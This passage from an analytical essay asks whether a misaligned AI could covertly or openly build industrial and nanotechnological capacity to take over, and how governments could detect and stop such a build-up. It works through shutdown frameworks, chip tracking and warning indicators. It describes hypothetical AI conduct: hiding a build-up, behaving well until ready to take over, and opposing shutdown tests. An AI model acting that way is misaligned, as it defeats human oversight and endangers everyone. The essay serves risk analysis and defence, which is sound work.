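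Researchers also need experiments to find out what they have made, and a microscope image can mislead them. In 2013 several groups, including Moriarty's, had images with lines between molecules, exactly where they expected hydrogen bonds. In the Nottingham images the lines were surprisingly bright, almost as bright as the bonds between carbon atoms. Czech researchers then used a fairly simple model to show that such lines could appear because the molecule on the end of the microscope's tip was bending. Reasoning alone achieved part of this, since the model explained existing images, and an AI might have seen the explanation at once and saved everyone a year of confusion. But it took a new experiment, in which another team found the same lines where there was no bond, to show convincingly that the model was right.

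Much of the remaining work is preparation. Somebody has to make the tool molecules, clean the surfaces, create a vacuum and cool the microscope. Measurements can also be slow. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *AI Imaging of Molecules in Complex Mixtures* reports that a proper survey of a molecular mixture takes weeks to months of round-the-clock microscope time. Automation helps because even the best operators get tired and make mistakes.

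If each of the 351 attempts in Cowie and colleagues' table took ten minutes, all of them together took about 59 hours. The project took years, so nearly all the time must have gone on other work, such as designing molecules, building microscopes and learning to interpret the images. An AI could do much of the thinking faster, and it could run a hundred microscopes at once if it could get them. It seems quite possible that it could do several decades of human research in a few years.

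Doing it in a few weeks is much harder to believe. Parallel experiments help when an AI has many options to test at one stage, but each generation of machines in Yudkowsky's story has to exist before it can build the next. Nobody has made a motor or an assembler by mechanosynthesis, so there is no record to show how many generations that would take or how often they would fail. Nanotechnology might eventually free the AI from industry, but until then it would need companies to keep supplying microscopes, chemicals and electricity.

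### How fast copying could go, and how hot

Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, in which nanotechnology is the last stage, uses living things to estimate how quickly very small machines might multiply. Small things generally grow faster because they have more surface for their size and so can take in material more quickly. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that anything as simple as a bacterium could rebuild a modern economy, so they look to animals with brains and suggest days or weeks as the fastest doubling time an automated industry could reach.

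Once the first kilogram of machines exists, it takes about 30 doublings to reach a million tonnes. That would take three months at one doubling every three days, nearly three and a half years at the rat's pace, and 30 years at one doubling a year, the rough estimate for the first robot factories.

The comparison with animals understates the difficulty, however. A rat eats food that other organisms have already turned into the molecules it needs, and it only has to make more rats. A machine that could rebuild industry would have to find or refine its own materials and make many things besides copies of itself. Rats prove that something very complicated can copy itself in six weeks, but that doesn't bring anyone closer to building a machine that can.

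Copying also takes energy, which ends up as heat. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), Freitas calculated how quickly self-copying machines could consume all life on Earth. He assumed they would need about 100 megajoules to convert each kilogram. If they took about 20 months, the heat would warm the planet by roughly 4 °C, and faster conversion would warm it more. As Rintamaki summarises the argument, runaway copying is possible, but the heat would make it easy to detect and prevent.

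That is reassuring about grey goo but less so about an AI trying to build a factory. The heat depends on how much material the machines convert, and a useful quantity of machinery would have only a tiny fraction of the mass of all life on Earth. People would also have to detect the machines early enough to stop them. If they noticed the machines at a thousandth of their final mass, only ten doublings would remain. Those would take more than a year at the rat's pace, but only a month at three days a doubling.

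## Whether a build-up would be noticed and stopped

Factories are much easier to notice than microscopic machines. Building enough factories to matter would take an AI months or years, and people who saw what was happening could refuse its orders, cut off its electricity or arrest its helpers. But the AI might not have to hide anything if companies and governments built the factories themselves and put it in charge, because few people would want to stop them.

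### What a build-up would leave behind

People would notice a large plant because it needs permits, a grid connection, deliveries and staff. Its suppliers would notice too, because making humanoid robots by the million would take more precision gears than the world now produces.

Researchers have studied hidden data centres more closely than hidden factories, because countries that agreed to limit AI would want to check for them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s, which are widely used Nvidia AI chips, at about 130 megawatts. It cites an estimate that only about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, so there aren't many to check. But chips become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year. At that rate, the same amount of computing would need only about 32 megawatts after three years.

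People are another source of evidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that investigators could interview a data centre's researchers, operators, hardware vendors and cooling technicians.

Investigators can also count chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), they can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them, and could probably trace all but about a million of the rest. The paper concludes that hiding the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but that nobody could rule it out. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because it needs relatively few chips and little else that leaves a physical trace.

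Observers would probably see a large build-up without knowing what it was for. A factory should be harder to hide than a data centre, since lorries have to bring materials in and take products out. But factories are also far more common, with well over 200,000 manufacturing sites in the United States alone, and a robot plant looks much the same from outside whether or not a hostile AI will control its robots.

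RAND's extinction report argues that the gravest threats would develop slowly enough for people to respond. In its climate scenario, as Vermeer explains in Scientific American, an AI would have to get industry to make a few hundred million tonnes of very powerful greenhouse gases without international monitors noticing. Scientists have detected far smaller amounts. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, had been about 13,000 tonnes a year higher since 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. This is encouraging, although the scientists took about five years to report the rise.

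The Existential Risk Observatory objects that an AI could take control with far less force than it would need to kill everyone. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, then surrendered. But the Dutch surrendered because Germany had a powerful army and air force, which had taken years to build. Germany had rearmed openly since 1935, and other governments saw this and did not stop it. An AI might likewise need a large, visible force before it could win with little violence, but the example also shows that governments can see a build-up and still fail to stop it.

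### Two secret state projects

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak. The army took charge of it in 1942, but the American public learned of it only in August 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima. Some outsiders knew much earlier. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and guessed that they were secretly working on a bomb. Spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow details during the project. Harry Truman, the senator who investigated Willow Run, also asked about the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, but in 1943 the Secretary of War persuaded him to drop the matter.

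The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for longer. It expanded in the early 1970s, just after the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. It came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in an officially civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected the cause, but the Soviet government blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists believed this explanation. Western governments learned the true scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

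In both cases, people who worked on the project gave away its most important secrets. An AI that relied on hired workers would run the same risk, and without a government behind it, it couldn't tell a senator to stop asking questions. But a plant run by robots would have few people who could talk. Secrets may also be easier to keep than these cases suggest, because both projects came to light.

AI could change the odds both for those hiding a build-up and for those trying to detect it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a contest between technologies that help a country develop nuclear weapons secretly and technologies that help others detect the work. It finds that rapid progress in AI makes the outcome very uncertain.

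### When there is nothing to hide

These detection methods would help little in Christiano's scenario, because the owners have automated their factories openly. Tesla has told its investors about its robot line, and the robot zones in *AI 2027* are official government policy, so satellite pictures of either would show only what was already public.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) approaches the problem through indications and warning, the intelligence agencies' term for spotting a threat before it arrives. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) about their work predicts that people will lose control "Gradually, and then suddenly," a phrase borrowed from Hemingway's description of going bankrupt.

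In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) calls the gradual part "slow capture", in which people come to depend on AI in one sector after another, lose the skills to do the work themselves, and let their supervision weaken. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that delegating work doesn't in itself mean losing control permanently, because people may still have the right to decide, a replacement for the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. In a factory, that would mean manual controls, workers who could use them, and a manager with the authority to order the change.

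Brian Jackson of RAND recommends that infrastructure operators preserve ways to run without AI, even though these cost money and are less efficient. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), he warns that if operators redesign a system so that it can't function without AI, failures will be extremely difficult to deal with. He is mainly concerned with accidents, but his warning applies even more strongly to a hostile AI, which would benefit from having no substitute.

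Shutting down industry would also be very costly, as Britain found when a single carmaker, Jaguar Land Rover, stopped production. Suppose an AI ran half a country's factories, and officials thought there was a 5% chance that it was hostile. If they shut it down, there would be a 95% chance that they had wrecked the economy for nothing. They might still be right to do it, but the decision would be very hard to defend, especially if the AI had an excellent record and was their main source of advice on whether to trust it.

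### Plans for a response

Gruetzemacher's framework, published in May 2026, starts from five things an out-of-control AI would depend on: data centres, networks, robots, production and power. He argues that the AI would need all five to function worldwide, though some of them might be enough for it to survive in one region. People could therefore contain it by taking these things away, even if they couldn't find every copy of it.

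For accidents, he proposes circuit-breakers, which would cut systems off automatically, as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. Against an AI that was deliberately resisting, officials would escalate through three classes of response, with higher approval needed at each step:

- Class 0: watch the AI more closely, isolate particular systems, and use other AIs against it.
- Class 1: shut down networks and groups of data centres, disable robots, and coordinate with other countries.
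- Class 2: shut down power and production, accepting catastrophic harm in order to prevent something worse.

A Class 2 shutdown would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher wants governments to prepare for one, partly so that leaders would be more willing to order it. He also warns that people would have to eliminate the AI before restoring what they had shut down, or the AI might start again.

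He suggests that officials use each class only when the incident is doing about as much damage as the response would. That is sensible for accidents, but it could fail badly against an AI that behaves well until it is ready to take over, because there would be hardly any damage to measure until it was too late. He partly allows for this by reserving Class 2 for cases where people are about to lose control, but somebody would still have to recognise that moment, and his framework does not cover detection.

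*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times to examine how prepared the United States is. Participants played the president's senior security advisers, who faced a huge cyberattack and later learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. They wanted a plan to find and shut down compromised systems, including robots, but said the country had neither the plan nor the means to carry it out. A two-hour exercise can't establish what every agency has prepared, but people who would need such a plan should know if one exists.

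There are few good options against an AI that has already spread around the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three that the United States might be able to use quickly and alone: nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics, a global internet shutdown, and another AI built to fight the rogue one. He found none of them likely to be reliable. The explosions might spare computers inside buildings while wrecking the power grid, and other nuclear states could mistake them for an attack.

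Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, which seem more promising early on. Even these have legal and practical problems. Jackson points out that firefighters clearly have the authority to cut power to a burning building, but their authority is much less clear if they only suspect that an AI inside is disrupting the local grid. Many customers may share one data centre, and its operator may struggle to tell whose AI is causing the trouble. He recommends building the ability to shut down one system without shutting down the rest.

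Some of the groundwork for stopping a build-up exists. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found that loss of control already appeared in a Californian law, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and some AI companies' safety policies, but that policymakers had no shared understanding of the term. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for an "off switch", the ability to halt dangerous AI activities, but governments would still have to build it.

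| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Emergency stops and safety systems in factories | In use, mainly against accidents |
| Automatic halts in share trading, power grids and nuclear reactors | In use, but not designed for AI |
| Laws and company policies that mention loss of control | Some in place |
| A way to shut down one AI in a shared data centre | Jackson's recommendation; hard to do now |
| A public scheme for reporting AI misbehaviour | Jackson's proposal |
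| Robots that stop working unless people regularly reauthorise them | Gruetzemacher's proposal |
| An "off switch" for dangerous AI activities | On paper only |

The measures in use were built for other purposes, and most of those designed for a hostile AI have not been put into practice. It is also unclear which would work best. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) surveyed 24 American experts for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* because it was still uncertain how effective the various legal and policy measures were.

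Some security goals may also conflict. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to make the systems behind AI more resilient, partly to deter conflict between rival states. But a data centre that could keep running through a foreign attack might be harder for its own government to switch off, unless the designers included a separate way to do so.

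### Warning signs that people could measure

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends early-warning systems for dangerous AI abilities and better reporting of incidents. It also tells policymakers to ask whether the evidence they are waiting for is likely to arrive in time for them to change course. For an industrial build-up, governments could start collecting some of that evidence now:

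- the share of industrial output from plants that people couldn't stop without the AI's cooperation;
- how much each important plant can produce with its AI switched off, and for how long;
- how many people the supply chain for AI still needs, which is the figure Cotra wants researchers to find;
- the share of robots that are making more robots or building factories, instead of making things people use;
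- the number of robots that can keep working without any human authorisation.

The first of these probably matters most. Counting plants could be misleading, because 5% of a country's plants might make nearly all its robots. Governments should therefore also report the figure separately for robots, chips and electricity. They shouldn't rely on owners' assurances. A plant could switch off its AI for a day each year to test whether the staff can stop the machines, restart them and make anything. Owners would object to the lost production, and a misaligned AI would also have a strong incentive to oppose the tests.

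All these figures could rise for innocent reasons, since automation saves money. Governments would therefore have to decide in advance at what level to act. Suppose plants that nobody could stop doubled their output every year while the country's total output stayed the same. A government that acted when those plants made an eighth of the total would have three years before they made all of it, but only one year if it waited until they made half.
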